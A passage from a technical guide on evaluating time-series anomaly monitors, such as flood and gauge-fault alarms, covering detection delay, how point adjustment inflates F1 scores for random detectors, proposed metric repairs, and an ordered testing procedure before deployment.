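If the Oklahoma network could wait 60 days for an answer, the simple median filter, which needs no training data, would be almost as good as the other methods. Only the mixture model would be usable if the network needed an answer in 15 days. Comparing the methods at a single threshold would hide this difference.

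A monitor that sorts alarms needs separate curves for faults and events, because a month's delay may be acceptable for a blocked gauge but not for a flood. The delay for an event should also be measured until the monitor labels it correctly. If it labels a flood "fault" after one minute and corrects this to "event" after an hour, the people who need the warning have waited an hour. An average can hide a few very long delays, so the share of events correctly identified before a deadline is also worth reporting.

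### Crediting a whole episode for one flag

Many studies of time series use a scoring shortcut called point adjustment. If the detector flags at least one reading in an abnormal episode, the scorer counts every reading in the episode as detected. The rationale is that one alert is enough for an operator to look at the whole episode. In a worked example in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85.

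Point adjustment can greatly raise the score of random flagging. Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, including one event that lasts for 500. A detector that flags 1% of readings at random will flag about 5 in the event and 95 outside it. Its precision is 5%, it detects 1% of the event's readings, and its F1 is about 0.02. The chance that at least one flag lands in the event is 99.3%. If one does, point adjustment counts all 500 of the event's readings as detected, which raises precision to about 500/595, or 84%, and F1 to 0.91.

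*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) attributes the flaw to how precision is calculated. The scorer can reasonably count the event as found, but it shouldn't credit the detector with 495 correct alarms it never raised. If the scorer counted the event as found and kept the true precision of 5%, F1 would be about 0.10. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites a finding that random guessing could outscore leading detectors under point adjustment.

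Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Credit the episode only if the detector flags at least K% of its readings. *Time Series Anomaly Detection using Diffusion-based Models* (2023) computes F1 at many values of K and uses the area under the resulting curve, which avoids having to choose one. At K = 20, the random detector above would almost never get the credit.
- Credit the episode only if an alarm comes within its first few readings. With a limit of ten readings, the random detector would succeed about 10% of the time.
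- Credit only the readings from the first alarm onwards, so that earlier detection earns a higher score.

The K% rule suits noisy detectors better than alarms meant for people. A monitor that raises one correct alarm at the start of a flood has worked as intended, but it would fail the rule at K = 20. For such alarms, it is more appropriate to set a deadline for detection and count every false alarm.

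*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested newer measures by using them to score random detectors on six public benchmarks. With one attempt per series, the random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 2% of series for the K% rule and precision-based measures, at most 5% for ROC-based measures, and at most 11% for affiliation-F1.

These safeguards weaken if someone makes many random attempts and reports only the best. In Lyu's paired comparison, this inflated a ROC-based measure but not its precision-based counterpart on 131 series, and the reverse never happened. The results support precision-based measures for rare anomalies, and they are a good reason to ask how many runs a published score was chosen from.

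### The order of the tests

With the threshold, the acceptable limits and the costs already fixed, the engineer should run the tests in this order:

1. Score long normal recordings and count the false alarms per day. This is cheap, and there is little point in going further with a monitor that nobody could tolerate.
2. Measure detection and delay for faults and events separately, and draw a curve of false alarms against delay for each.
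3. Fill in the three-by-three table, and report the share of events dismissed as faults and the share of faults accepted as events.
4. Recalculate precision and total cost for the expected rates of faults and events in service, and compare the cost with having no monitor.
5. Check how many of the model's wrong outputs get through, then replay whole scenarios with and without the monitor.

A poor result in most of these tests is a reason to adjust the monitor and test it again on fresh data. But if events can kill people, the operator should not deploy a monitor that may be dismissing more events as faults than the operator has agreed to accept, even if the other results are good.

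The limit should apply to the highest plausible share of events dismissed, given the size of the test, not just to the observed share. With a limit of 10%, monitor C clearly fails because it dismissed 30 of 100 events. Monitor D dismissed only 5 of 100, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 10.2%, so D should not be deployed either until it passes a test with more events.
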